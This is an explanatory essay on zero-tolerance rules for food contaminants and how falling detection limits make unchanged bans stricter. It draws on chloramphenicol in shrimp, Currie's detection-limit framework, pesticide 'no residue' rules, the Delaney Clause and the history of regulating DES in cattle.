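# Zero-tolerance standards and improving detection methods

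## What it means to detect a trace, and why zero cannot be measured

Under a zero-tolerance standard, any detected amount of a substance is a violation. Governments and sports bodies have written such rules for drug residues in food, pesticides on crops, doping agents in athletes' urine and drugs in drivers' blood. Whether a sample breaks the rule depends partly on how little the laboratory can detect, and the smallest amount that chemists can detect has fallen about a millionfold since the 1950s.

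A shipment of shrimp containing 2 parts per billion of the antibiotic chloramphenicol would have passed the official US test in 2001. By the summer of 2002, the same shipment would have failed because government laboratories had switched to a more sensitive method, although the ban on the drug had not changed.

In June 2002, the US Food and Drug Administration explained that the older method for detecting chloramphenicol worked down to 5 parts per billion, while the new one could confirm the drug at 1 part per billion (FDA, 2002). The agency's chemists were already working towards 0.3. US regulations prohibited chloramphenicol in food animals because nobody had been able to identify a safe level of human exposure, and the agency said it would refuse any shipment in which it confirmed the drug. Over the following year, its laboratories found chloramphenicol in many samples of imported food,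 according to a later FDA laboratory bulletin.

### Parts per million, billion and trillion

Chemists usually state traces in food as proportions by weight. One part per million (ppm) is a milligram in a kilogram, one part per billion (ppb) is a microgram in a kilogram, and one part per trillion (ppt) is a nanogram in a kilogram. Food Safety Magazine's *Chasing “Zero” in Chemical Contaminant Analysis* (2006) compares 1 ppm to an inch in 16 miles, 1 ppb to an inch in 16,000 miles, and 1 ppt to an inch in 16 million miles. In terms of time, 1 ppm is about a minute in two years, and 1 ppt is a second in 32,000 years.

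Amounts this small still contain a great many molecules. Felsot (1998), in *Numbers, Numbers Everywhere—And Not a Drop of Meaning*, calculated that a litre of water with one part per quadrillion (ppq) of the pesticide DDT, a thousand times below 1 ppt, would hold over a billion molecules of DDT. By the same calculation, ten grams of shrimp with 0.1 ppb of chloramphenicol would hold nearly two trillion molecules of the drug. A sample can therefore contain far too little of a substance for any food test to detect and still hold a large number of its molecules.

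### Blanks, noise and two kinds of error

A residue test does not count molecules. The analyst grinds up the food, draws the substance out with a solvent, concentrates the extract and passes it through an instrument that produces an electrical signal. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in Evaluation of Analytical Methods Including Detection and Quantification Capabilities*, a set of recommendations for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, describes the simplest case as

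y = B + Ax + e

where y is the signal, x the amount of the substance, A the signal that each unit of it adds, and e a random error. B is the blank: the signal from a sample that contains none of the substance.

A blank, a sample without the substance under test, rarely gives a reading of zero. The instrument produces some background signal, other compounds in the food can produce a signal in the same place as the substance, and the reagents may contain traces of the substance itself. Felsot gives the example of methylene chloride, a common solvent, which suppliers sell at 99.9% purity. That leaves 1,000 ppm of impurities in a liquid that chemists use to look for 1 ppb of something else. Laboratories therefore run blanks beside the real samples. To check an FDA method, Stuart, Rupp and Hurlbut (2003), in *LC/MS/MS Analysis of Chloramphenicol in Crawfish Meat*, analysed five portions of untreated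 crawfish along with twenty-five portions spiked with 0.1 to 1 ppb of chloramphenicol.

Repeated measurements of blanks give readings that scatter around an average. This scatter is the noise, usually measured by the standard deviation, σ₀. Readings from samples with a very small amount of the substance scatter too, and the two sets overlap. Wherever the analyst draws the line between "detected" and "not detected", some blanks will land above it (false positives) and some contaminated samples below it (false negatives). Raising the line reduces false positives but increases false negatives. To reduce both for the same amount of substance, the laboratory has to reduce the noise.

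### Currie's three levels

For a long time chemists had no agreed way to draw the line. In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), took eight common recipes for a "detection limit" and applied them all to one task, counting a weak radioactive source for ten minutes. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, as NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* recounts. Part of the trouble was that people used the same words for the amount a method can detect and the amount it can measure. Currie defined three levels instead:

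- The critical level, L_C, is the reading above which the analyst declares the substance detected. With a 5% risk of a false positive, L_C = 1.645σ₀.
- The limit of detection (LOD), L_D, is the true amount that will give a reading above L_C on all but a chosen share of occasions. With a 5% risk of a false negative, L_D = 1.645σ₀ + 1.645σ₀ = 3.29σ₀.
- The limit of quantitation, L_Q, is the true amount at which the scatter of the readings is small enough for a useful measurement. If "small enough" means a standard deviation of 10% of the amount, L_Q = 10σ₀.

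Analysts compare a measured result with the critical level. The other two levels describe, before anyone tests a sample, what the method can do. US drinking-water law uses the practical quantitation level, which is related to the limit of quantitation.

The factor 1.645 comes from the normal (bell-shaped) curve, on which 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. It is correct only if the errors follow that curve, the laboratory knows σ₀ and the average blank well, and the noise is the same at the limit of detection as at zero. These conditions are often not met in practice. If the laboratory measures a single blank beside each sample, the noise of both affects the result, and the three factors grow by √2, to 2.33, 4.65 and 14.1. If it has estimated σ₀ from only five blanks, Currie's recommendations replace 1.645 with 2.132. Noise that increases with the amount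 raises the limit of quantitation most. In one of Currie's examples, that limit rises from 10σ₀ to 16.67σ₀.

Suppose that a laboratory's blanks scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3 ppb and that all the simple assumptions hold. Its critical level is then 0.49 ppb, its limit of detection 0.99 ppb and its limit of quantitation 3 ppb. The chance of the verdict "detected" rises smoothly with the true amount:

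| True amount in the sample | Chance of "detected" |
|---|---|
| 0 ppb | 5% |
| 0.3 ppb | 26% |
| 0.49 ppb (critical level) | 50% |
| 0.7 ppb | 75% |
| 0.99 ppb (limit of detection) | 95% |
| 3 ppb (limit of quantitation) | over 99.9% |

A reading of 0.7 ppb counts as a detection here, but with a standard deviation of 0.3 ppb, it is a poor estimate of how much is there.

The 5% risks are defaults, and a regulator enforcing a zero-tolerance standard may well want different ones. Among 1,000 clean shipments, a 5% risk means about 50 false alarms, and an importer could lose the cargo each time. An older convention set the line at three standard deviations, which reduces false positives to about 0.15%. But many chemists then quoted the same figure as their limit of detection, and as Currie points out, a sample containing that amount goes undetected half the time. In the worked example, the line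 would be at 0.9 ppb, and shrimp with 0.9 ppb would pass half of its tests. Felsot recommends quoting six standard deviations, here 1.8 ppb, as the amount a laboratory can reliably detect.

Laboratories also guard against false positives by checking the identity of what they find. Stuart and colleagues, for example, compared the pattern of fragments from the suspected drug with that from a pure sample.

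Detection limits remained in dispute after Currie's scheme. An abstract published by the standards body ASTM describes them as a continuing source of controversy, with different programmes using different formulas and terms.

### Why "not detected" never means "absent"

In the table, a sample with 0.3 ppb of the drug comes back "not detected" about three times in four. Currie therefore advises laboratories to report the estimated amount with its uncertainty for such a result, rather than zero. Even a reading of exactly 0 ppb would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true amount of up to 0.49 ppb.

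Repeating the test lowers the limit of detection, but slowly. The average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of σ₀/√n, so 100 analyses of the same shrimp would lower the limit from 0.99 to about 0.1 ppb, and reaching about 0.01 ppb would take 10,000 analyses. No finite number of tests brings it to zero. Repetition also doesn't reduce errors that are the same every time, such as those from a faulty calibration.

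Even with a perfect blank, a negative result cannot prove absence. Radioactivity is the clearest example, because a counter can in principle have no background at all, so a single count proves that something radioactive is present. But decay is random, and a source that averages one count per run will give none in 37% of runs. To reduce the misses to 5%, the source must average three counts per run, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. Currie derived this limit of detection for the zero-background case in 1972.

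### Whose limit it is

Chloramphenicol has no detection limit of its own, because the limit depends on how it is measured. According to Currie, a detection limit is meaningless unless the whole measurement process is specified, including how the sample is prepared, which compounds interfere and how the data are treated.

According to a 2002 FDA laboratory bulletin, the official US method could detect chloramphenicol in shrimp down to 5 ppb, Canada's down to 2.5 ppb and the European Union's down to 0.3 ppb. Shrimp containing 1 ppb could therefore have passed as "free of residues" in the United States but tested positive in the European Union.

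The type of sample matters because each food contains its own interfering compounds. FDA chemists had a working method for shrimp in 2002, but Stuart and colleagues still had to test it separately on crawfish. Felsot illustrates the effect with invented but plausible readings for DDT in water. In distilled water, the standard deviation is 0.34 ppt and the reliable limit is 2.1 ppt. In natural water, which contains unknown organic compounds, the standard deviation is about 1.5 ppt and the limit is 8.8 ppt.

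Reporting limits also differ between laboratories doing the same task. For the insecticide diazinon in water, Felsot found limits of 2 ppt at one US Geological Survey laboratory, 45 ppt at another and 70 ppt at Washington State's Department of Ecology. The federal guideline for protecting aquatic life was 9 ppt, so only the first laboratory could have determined whether a stream met it.

### How the limits fell

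According to Felsot's review of the older literature, laboratories in the early 1950s could detect pesticides in soil and plants at parts per million, but few could detect anything at parts per billion. The first large improvement came from combining gas chromatography with a new detector. In a gas chromatograph, a stream of gas carries the vaporised sample through a long coated tube, and different compounds leave the tube at different times. The electron-capture detector, which the British chemist James Lovelock developed in 1959, sits at the end of the tube. A radioactive foil in the detector keeps a small, steady current flowing, and molecules that contain chlorine or fluorine capture electrons and make the current dip. DDT and many other pesticides of the time contained chlorine.

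Ettre and Morris (2007), in *The Saga of the Electron-Capture Detector*, date the first reports of the detector's use on pesticide residues to August 1961, by chemists at Shell, and October 1961, by chemists at the FDA. By the summer of 1962, one manufacturer was advertising a visible peak from a picogram, a trillionth of a gram. Two FDA chemists, Cook and Williams (1965), reported in *Pesticide Residues* that methods had "advanced rapidly" in the two years to October 1964. In the summer of 1967, Lovelock measured a refrigerant gas in the air on the Irish coast at about 50 parts per trillion.

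This equipment was weak at identifying compounds, because two can leave the tube at the same moment. A mass spectrometer helps tell them apart by breaking up molecules and sorting the pieces by mass. Mass spectrometers came into residue work in the 1980s, according to a timeline by the AGRO Division of the American Chemical Society. In tandem mass spectrometry, the instrument selects ions of one mass, breaks them up by colliding them with a gas, and sorts the fragments by mass. In 2003, Stuart and colleagues used this technique with liquid chromatography to measure and identify chloramphenicol at 0.1 ppb, while the electron-capture method had been unable to go below 5 ppb.

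Phenomenex's *Chloramphenicol from Shrimp and Other Marine Food Products by LC-MS/MS* (2022), an equipment maker's note, gives a still lower limit of quantitation of 0.001 ppb, or 1 ppt. The vendor based this figure on calibration standards. Currie warned that limits come out much too small when the calibration leaves out part of the process, so a routine laboratory may not match it. Chemists measuring dioxins in human blood serum need to reach parts per quadrillion, and The Analytical Scientist, a trade magazine, notes that keeping out background contamination at that level takes great care.

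The dates when detection reached each level depend on the substance and on whether one counts the best laboratories or ordinary ones. A German industry graphic, Lacke und Farben's *Der unglaubliche Fortschritt der Analytischen Chemie* (2019), dates detection at parts per billion to the 1980s and at parts per trillion to the 1990s. Those dates are decades too late for the chlorinated compounds that suited Lovelock's detector.

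Lowering the reporting limit can increase the share of samples in which a survey finds a chemical, even if the amount in the field hasn't changed. When laboratories reported the herbicide atrazine only above 1 ppb, they found it in 1–2% of the midwestern US wells they sampled. With a reporting limit of 0.003 ppb, the share was 46%. Felsot, who cites these figures, thinks atrazine had probably been in groundwater since soon after its first use.

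Whether detection limits keep falling depends partly on money. *Chasing "Zero"* points out that the most sensitive instruments are expensive and need skilled operators, so a laboratory that adopts them may test fewer samples. *Global Regulatory Mandates as Drivers for Advanced Chemical Analysis in Food Safety* (2026), a review of food-testing rules, calls tandem mass spectrometry the universal standard for screening many residues at once. It concludes that the push towards ever smaller amounts has reached "practical and operational limits", which are limits of cost and effort. The strict default limit that the review discusses, 0.01 milligrams per kilogram (10 ppb), is 10,000 times the figure that Phenomenex gives for chloramphenicol.

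### Four things a rule can mean by zero

In 2001, the shrimp with 2 ppb of chloramphenicol would have violated a ban on any trace of the drug and, if a farmer had dosed the pond, a ban on adding it. The shrimp would have met a rule that the official test must find none. Nobody could have said whether it met a rule that the food must do no harm.

"None added" is a rule about conduct. Under the US ban on using chloramphenicol in food animals, for example, a farmer who uses the drug breaks the rule even if it has left the animal by harvest. A laboratory result is only evidence of the offence, and sometimes a sensitive instrument isn't needed to obtain it. In 2003, inspectors found the textile dye Sudan I in ground chillies at up to 4,000 ppm. Trace methods matter more when the adulterated spice is a minor ingredient in another food, as with the Worcester sauce that British authorities had recalled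 in 2005.

A "none present" rule is about the food itself. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Zero tolerances* (2012) states that, for pesticides on raw crops, "no amount of the pesticide chemical may remain" when the crop is offered for shipment. A US appeals court, in an opinion on DDT that Justia reproduces, called a zero tolerance "a ban on any residue at all". A laboratory can show that a crop breaks such a rule, but not that it complies.

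Officials can enforce a zero-tolerance standard only as "none detected," and that standard becomes stricter as instruments improve. *Chasing "Zero"* observes that once people judge a contaminant unacceptable, they typically set zero at the current limit of detection.

The best-known "no harm" rule, which is a rule about risk, is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 US provision that no food additive found to cause cancer in humans or animals may be deemed safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* describes it as a "zero-risk" standard. Felsot objects to treating detection as a sign of harm. By his calculation, a child weighing 10 kilograms would have to drink 500 litres a day of water containing 10 ppt of DDT to reach the daily dose that the US Environmental Protection Agency considers free of appreciable risk.

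The objection is strong where toxicologists have established a safe dose. They had not established one for chloramphenicol, because the drug's effects on different patients are unpredictable. This doesn't show that 0.1 ppb in shrimp injures anyone, and the trade body Global Seafood Alliance publicly asked whether it did in *Does trace contamination at levels as low as 0.1 μg per kilogram*. But it leaves a regulator with no safe dose for calculating a legal limit. Under the federal rule on pesticides, in the text that FindLaw gives as current in January 2025, one reason for setting a zero tolerance is that nobody has reliably determined a safe level in the diet of two species of warm-blooded animals.

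## How an unchanged ban grows stricter when laboratories improve

Where nobody knows a safe dose, regulators have often banned a substance at any amount that a laboratory can detect. Such a ban catches more products as laboratories improve, even if the products stay the same. The argument has four premises:

1. The rule forbids any detected amount of the substance.
2. Many products contain traces too small for the present test to detect.
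3. The detection limit falls.
4. The amounts in the products don't change.

It follows that more products break the rule, although people's exposure to the substance is the same as before. Each premise can be false.

### Where the argument can fail

A rule forbids any detected amount only if it specifies neither a permitted amount nor a test. Under a limit of 1 ppm, a crop with 0.2 ppm passes no matter how sensitive the instrument is. A rule that names a particular test also stays equally strict until someone changes the test. An agency can decline to act on very small amounts regardless of the rule's wording. The FDA has kept the option to act on them, because its guidance allows legal action at the lowest detectable amount of a contaminant when the agency has set no limit for it.

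Whether traces are widespread depends on the substance. DDT persists for so long that chemists in the early 1960s were finding it "almost everywhere", according to Cook and Williams. A pesticide that breaks down within days may leave nothing to find at harvest. The Council for Agricultural Science and Technology (CAST, 2024) reports that a majority of the FDA's samples contained no detectable pesticide residues, but such surveys can't establish that the food was free of residues, because the amounts may have been too small for the FDA's methods to detect.

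A ban grows stricter only when the detection limit falls in the laboratories that enforce it, and these can be years behind the best. Cook and Williams described equipment that could detect some chlorinated pesticides at 0.01 to 0.001 ppm by October 1964. Richard Merrill, a law professor, had been the FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s. His *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (1988) reports that in a study of residues in food published in 1966, the detection limit for all but one group of pesticides was still 0.05 ppm.

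More sensitive methods can also produce more false positives, so some of the extra violations may be laboratory errors. Cook and Williams warned that solvents stored in plastic containers could pick up compounds that set off the detector, and that a badly prepared column could break down one pesticide into products that looked like another.

The last premise, that the amounts don't change, is often hard to check. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported 253 chemicals in drinking water in 1973 and had identified more than 700 by 1979, according to Merrill. Those totals alone don't show whether the water had become dirtier or detection had improved. Amounts can also fall, because producers who fear a violation may stop using the substance. In that case the tightening has reduced exposure, which counts in its favour.

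One comparison by Merrill avoids this difficulty because it keeps the food constant. Between 1980 and 1982, FDA researchers found residues of 60 chemicals when they analyzed 120 food items. The levels of 39 of these chemicals were below 0.05 ppm, roughly the detection limit in 1955. Chemists using 1955 methods would probably have missed those 39 in the same food.

### A worked illustration

How fast violations rise depends on how much the amounts vary from sample to sample. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that every sample of some food contains a substance, with a median of 1 ppb, and that the amounts follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell-shaped curve. Most samples then have small amounts and a few have large ones. Let the geometric standard deviation be 5, so that about two-thirds of the samples lie between a fifth of the median and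 five times the median (0.2 to 5 ppb). If we ignore measurement noise, the share of samples above a detection limit of L ppb is

share = 1 − Φ(ln L / ln 5)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. For a limit of 10 ppb, ln 10 / ln 5 is 1.43, and about 8% of the curve lies above that.

| Detection limit | Samples that test positive | Share of all the residue in those samples |
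|---|---|---|
| 100 ppb | 0.2% | 11% |
| 10 ppb | 8% | 57% |
| 1 ppb | 50% | 95% |
| 0.1 ppb | 92% | 99.9% |

The food is the same in every row, with an average of 3.7 ppb. Under a zero-tolerance standard, a producer with a typical product would almost never fail at the first laboratory but would fail about half the time at the third.

The right-hand column shows how much of the substance the failing samples contain, which helps in judging whether the extra violations are worth finding. At a limit of 10 ppb, only 8% of samples fail, but they contain more than half of the substance. When the limit falls from 1 to 0.1 ppb, another 42% of samples fail, and these contain only 5% of the substance.

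These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If half of the samples contained none of the substance, the percentages of positive samples would halve, and better detection could not push violations above 50%. If the amounts varied less, with a geometric standard deviation of 2, almost no samples would violate the ban at a detection limit of 10 ppb and almost all would at 0.1 ppb.

### The vanishing zero

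In US food law, this problem first arose with pesticides. In July 1954, Congress passed *Public Law 518*, which allowed the government to set a legal limit, called a tolerance, for a pesticide on a raw crop, and to set it "at zero level". In 1956, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote that the FDA could reject an application or set a tolerance of zero if the manufacturer's data on toxicity or residues were inadequate. A zero tolerance therefore didn't necessarily mean that anyone had shown the pesticide to be dangerous in small amounts.

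A zero limit could also apply to a pesticide by default, without anyone setting it. A notice in the Federal Register (1995) explains that food with a pesticide residue is "adulterated" and cannot legally be shipped between states unless the pesticide has a tolerance or an exemption. If a use left nothing on the crop, the manufacturer didn't need a tolerance, and the Department of Agriculture registered the product on a "no residue" basis.

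In practice, "no residue" meant that the chemists of the day had found none. Until the mid-1950s, according to a review that Merrill quotes, analysts usually reported anything under 0.05 ppm "in all good faith, as zero or nondetectable". Suppose a farmer sprayed a crop as the label directed and 0.02 ppm of a chlorinated pesticide remained at harvest. In 1955 the crop would have passed as free of residues. By 1964 a chemist with the equipment that Cook and Williams describe could have found the pesticide in a crop sprayed the same way, and without a tolerance that crop would have been adulterated. People came to call this problem the "vanishing zero".

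In 1965 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised the government to give up "no residue" and "zero tolerance" in regulating pesticides. The government then moved to tolerances for "negligible residues", which federal rules defined as residues that would add a toxicologically insignificant amount to the daily diet. This usually meant less than 1/2,000 of the amount that had no effect in feeding studies on the most sensitive animal species.

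A tolerance of this kind depends on feeding studies, so it doesn't change when instruments improve. If the tolerance is 0.1 ppm, a laboratory that becomes able to detect 0.001 ppm will find more residues but no more violations. The government didn't remove every zero, however. The federal rule on zero tolerances stayed in force, as did the default zero for pesticides with neither a tolerance nor an exemption.

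### The Delaney Clause

Congress had taken the opposite approach to food additives. James Delaney, a New York congressman, had chaired a House committee that investigated chemicals in food in the early 1950s. In 1955 the FDA raised its tolerance for Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, from zero to 1 ppm, after an expert committee concluded that this amount would pose no hazard to the public. Delaney thought the decision had opened a door to carcinogens in food, and at the House hearings on a food additives bill he said the door "should be slammed shut and locked".

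The FDA opposed Delaney's provision, arguing that its own draft already required proof of safety and that there was no reason to single out cancer. The House Commerce Committee left the provision out of the bill it reported on July 28, 1958, but added it before the House debated the bill on August 13. According to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the committee apparently made the late change to win Delaney's support.

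By then the FDA's parent department had withdrawn its objection and rewritten the provision. The department feared that Delaney's wording would ban anything that caused any type of cancer in any animal by any route, including common materials in the diet. In its final form, the Delaney Clause provides that "no additive shall be deemed to be safe" if it is found to cause cancer in people or animals that eat it, or if other "tests which are appropriate for the evaluation of the safety of food additives" show that it causes cancer.

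These words mention neither an amount nor a method for detecting the additive in food. Detection matters because of how a food additive is defined. The definition covers most substances whose intended use may reasonably be expected to make them part of food. Chemicals in packaging count if they are likely to pass into the food, and by the late 1970s manufacturers were using as many as 10,000 substances in contact with food. Merrill (1978), in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*, argued that improvements in chemistry "irresistibly enlarge" the class of potential additives, because chemists keep finding traces of packaging that once seemed unable to get into food.

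The FDA went further with acrylonitrile, an ingredient of some plastic drinks bottles. Less than 10 ppb of it ended up in the drink, whereas manufacturers used the sweetener saccharin at about 400 ppm. Bottle makers argued that improved bottles would release too little to detect. The FDA's Commissioner rejected this argument in 1977 because older bottles with more acrylonitrile in the plastic had released measurable amounts, so the agency could presume that the new ones would release some too. Under this reasoning, a substance could count as an additive before any laboratory had found it in the food. Courts later had to decide whether the FDA could overlook such small amounts.

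The Clause also depends on tests for cancer, which toxicologists were improving at the same time. In 1957 W. C. Hueper of the National Cancer Institute could name only four direct food additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminants as possible causes of cancer. According to figures from the biochemist Bruce Ames, quoted by Merrill, the institute later tested about 200 chemicals over eight years and judged 60% of them carcinogenic. Ames noted that the institute may have picked the more suspicious chemicals. Even so, the Clause could now apply to a familiar substance if chemists detected it in food for the first time or if toxicologists found that it gave rats tumours.

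Congress later narrowed the Clause. In 1962 it made an exception for carcinogens given to livestock if an approved test found no residue in the food, and in 1996 it moved pesticide residues to a separate standard. Other food additives remained subject to the Clause, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

### The case for a strict zero

Supporters of a strict zero had better reasons than examples involving parts per trillion suggest, though such examples easily make the rule look foolish. Their main reason was that no one knew what amount of a carcinogen was safe. In 1960 Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, asked Congress to apply the same ban to colour additives. He testified that "no one knows how to set a safe tolerance" for a substance that causes cancer in animals. He said scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer but had no reliable basis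 for choosing a permitted amount. He promised to return to Congress if research ever supplied one.

This position was reasonable in 1960, but only while scientists could not estimate the risk from low doses, as Flemming himself seemed to recognise. That same year, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee predicted that they would soon be able to do so. The panel considered a ban foolish if it kept out useful chemicals that caused cancer in animals only at very high doses. Flemming's promise left the decision with Congress, so the Clause could remain unchanged even after scientists had learned to estimate the risk.

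Supporters also valued a zero limit because it left nothing to bargain over. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that the Delaney provision, hated by industry and loved by the public, had withstood decades of steady attack by lobbyists. The history of Aramite lends this argument some support. The experts who thought 1 ppm harmless also recommended more feeding studies. In December 1958, after seeing the results, the FDA put the tolerance back to zero, having formally permitted the residue for three years.

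A bright line doesn't end the bargaining, though, because people can argue about what falls on each side of it. Merrill counted only four cases up to 1988 in which the FDA relied on the Clause to keep a substance out of food. In the 1970s the Clause could have made illegal all fish contaminated with PCBs, a group of carcinogenic industrial chemicals. The agency avoided this by deciding that such contaminants were not food additives, since they served no purpose in food. This was probably sensible, but it means the Clause was never as strict in practice as on paper.

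Better detection can also reveal exposures that matter. In the 1850s Arthur Hassall examined English food and drugs under a microscope and found adulteration that no other method could reveal. Peter Hutt, a food and drug lawyer, recounted in *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation* (1985) that Hassall's research led Parliament to pass three new laws. Hutt argued that a country should never be afraid of finding more contaminants at lower levels.

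A more recent case concerns p-toluidine, an animal carcinogen. Chemists using a method with a detection limit of at least 250 ppm had failed to find it in Green No. 6, a colour used in drugs and cosmetics. In 1982 a method that worked down to 10 ppm confirmed an average of 393 ppm in the colour. That is more than a tiny trace, and an agency that dismissed every new finding as a product of better instruments would have missed it.

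### From a trace to a dose

Hutt also thought that chemists had a duty to explain what their findings meant. A residue test gives at best a concentration, and a result reported only as "detected" doesn't give even that. To work out a dose, a toxicologist multiplies the concentration by the amount of food eaten and usually divides by body weight. An adult of 70 kilograms who eats 200 grams a day of a food containing 1 ppb takes in 0.2 micrograms a day, or about 0.003 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. That dose could be trivial for one substance and worrying for another.

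CAST's *Interpreting Pesticide Residues in Food* (2019) concludes that US consumers' dietary exposure to pesticides is typically several orders of magnitude below levels of potential health concern. It finds no direct evidence that typical exposure poses any health risk. These findings don't address Flemming's worry about carcinogens with no known safe dose.

For such substances, regulators often assume that the risk is proportional to the dose. No dose is then entirely safe, but a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. On this assumption, if people ate all of the invented food in the table in equal portions, the samples with between 0.1 and 1 ppb would cause about 5% of the cancers caused by the substance. Lowering the detection limit from 1 to 0.1 ppb would nearly double the number of violations in order to reach that 5%. This could be worth doing if the substance causes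 thousands of cancers and hardly worth doing if it causes one in a century, but nobody can tell which is true from the number of positive tests.

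## A ban that depends on what the approved test finds: DES in livestock

Congress made its 1962 exception to the Delaney Clause for livestock with one drug in mind, the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES). The exception applied only if an approved test found no residue in the food. In 1979 the FDA banned DES in cattle and sheep, although nobody had reported finding a residue with that test.

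DES imitates the hormone estrogen, and cattle that receive it gain weight faster on less feed. Scientists in Iowa first fed it to cattle in 1953, according to *The Present and Future Status of Growth Stimulants in Feedlot Cattle* (1974) by Fox, the field research director of Hess & Clark, which made the drug. The FDA approved DES as a feed additive in 1954 and as a pellet implanted in the ear in 1955. Tests on mice had detected no residue in the meat 48 hours after the cattle's last dose. In 1972 Senator William Proxmire estimated that more than half of American beef came from cattle fed DES (Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare, *Regulation of Diethylstilbestrol (DES), 1972*).

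The drug also causes cancer in laboratory animals, so after 1958 the Delaney Clause prevented the FDA from approving new DES products, while existing ones stayed on sale. The 1962 exception, known as the DES proviso, removed this obstacle.

### From adding a carcinogen to finding one

The proviso set two conditions. The drug had to be harmless to the animals, and the government had to determine that, when farmers followed the label, tests would find "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs. The tests had to be ones that the FDA's parent department had "prescribed or approved" by regulation.

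Merrill pointed out in 1978 that the Delaney Clause required officials to ask whether someone was adding a carcinogen to food, whereas under the proviso they asked whether an approved test would find it there. If the approved test could detect DES only down to 2 ppb, a liver with 1 ppb counted as having "no residue".

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), reprints much of what Congress heard about this. Arthur Flemming, still the cabinet secretary over the FDA, sent Congress a first draft of the proviso in May 1960. Some witnesses at earlier hearings had feared that the FDA would keep demanding finer tests to withdraw permissions it had already given. Flemming denied any plan for "a never-ending search for more and more delicate methods of analysis". He wrote that his department would follow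 "the rule of reason" and would not change an approved method "until new scientific developments clearly demonstrate the need". He didn't say whether a better instrument would count as such a development, or whether only evidence that smaller amounts were dangerous would count.

Flemming's successor, Abraham Ribicoff, told Congress in 1962 that the proviso would leave the principle of the Delaney Clause "unimpaired". This was not literally true, because meat could now legally contain a carcinogen in amounts too small for the approved test to detect.

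Leonor Sullivan, a member of the House, proposed deleting the proviso. New tests often revealed harmful residues that earlier ones had missed, she said, "but by then the damage is done". A few years earlier, the government had spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market after residues of a carcinogen turned up in the skin of birds that officials had considered safe. Several members replied to Sullivan, but none disputed her account of how the proviso would work, and the House voted down her amendment.

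### The mouse test and the gas chromatograph

In 1963 the FDA approved two tests. In the first, the mouse uterine assay, a laboratory fed liver from treated cattle to immature mice and then weighed each mouse's uterus, which grows in response to estrogen. The assay could detect 2 ppb, but it responded to any estrogen, including natural ones. The second test, paper chromatography, was supposed to show whether the estrogen was DES, but it worked only above about 10 ppb. If a liver contained 5 ppb of DES, the mice would respond, but the laboratory could not show that DES was the cause.

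The official test needed many mice in carefully controlled cages and took more than two weeks, by which time the meat had normally gone to market. The Department of Agriculture judged the test impractical and did not use it when monitoring meat for residues, according to the FDA's *Diethylstilbestrol; Withdrawal of Approval of New Animal Drug Applications; Commissioner's Decision* (1979). The test's lack of positive results is therefore weak evidence that the meat was free of DES.

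In 1971 the department began using gas chromatography, which could detect DES down to 0.5 ppb. For the first months of 1972 it reported residues in about 0.5% of its samples. On April 15 it began to report amounts below 2 ppb as well, and from then until July 8 the share was 3.6%. Proxmire, who had introduced a bill to ban DES, broke this figure down for the committee: 2.06% of samples contained less than 2 ppb and 1.54% contained more. (He said "parts per million", evidently by mistake.)

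About two-thirds of the increase came from counting smaller amounts. The rest is harder to explain, because the share of samples above the old limit tripled even though the FDA had lengthened the withdrawal period (the time before slaughter when farmers must stop giving the drug) from two days to seven. The tripling is a rough figure, since only 54 residues had been reported since January. Part of it may also have come from the more sensitive method, which misses fewer samples just above the old limit. Still, Proxmire had reason to say that better measurement explained only some of the rise.

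Later counts depended on how much confirmation the department required. In 1972 it found residues in 36 of 2,003 cattle livers, according to the Federal Register (1979). By 1975 it was confirming its findings with a mass spectrometer, which could confirm DES only down to about 2 ppb. In 1976 it tested about 1,780 cattle livers and confirmed residues in nine. It listed another 29 findings that year as "presumptive" because gas chromatography had detected DES but the mass spectrometer had not confirmed it.

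### Following the drug with radioactive carbon

The most sensitive evidence came from experiments in the early 1970s. Department scientists replaced some of the carbon atoms in DES with radioactive carbon-14, gave it to cattle, and measured the radiation in the animals' tissues after slaughter. Cattle process the radioactive drug in the same way as ordinary DES.

| How the cattle received DES | Radioactive DES | Time before slaughter | Residue in the liver |
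|---|---|---|---|
| In feed | 10 mg, one dose | 7 days | 0.13 and 0.37 ppb |
| In feed | 10 mg, one dose | 10 days | 0.08 ppb |
| In feed | 5 mg, over three days | 7 days | 0.03 ppb |
| Implant | 28 mg | 30 to 120 days | 0.07 to 0.13 ppb |
| Implant | 15 mg | 120 days | 0.035 ppb |
| Implant | 32 mg | 120 days | 0.12 ppb |

The first two rows count all the radioactivity as if it were DES. When the scientists analysed one of the seven-day livers further, they could confirm only 22% of its radioactivity as DES, which would be between 0.03 and 0.08 ppb. Even the largest figure in the table is less than a fifth of the lowest level the mouse test could detect.

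The doses were also small. The rules allowed a steer 20 mg a day, so it could take in 2,700 mg over 135 days of feeding, or 270 times the radioactive dose in the first experiment. The FDA inferred that normal use would leave larger residues. That is plausible, but they would not be 270 times larger, because the animal eliminates the drug throughout the feeding period.

Hess & Clark, which had supplied the radioactive pellets, argued that the residues might come from an impurity in them. A chemist at the Worcester Foundation for Experimental Biology retested the livers and identified DES, or compounds that readily turn back into it. The implant figures in the last two rows come from the manufacturers. One of their witnesses recalculated the results to allow for contamination and still found some DES after 120 days, though he called the data marginal.

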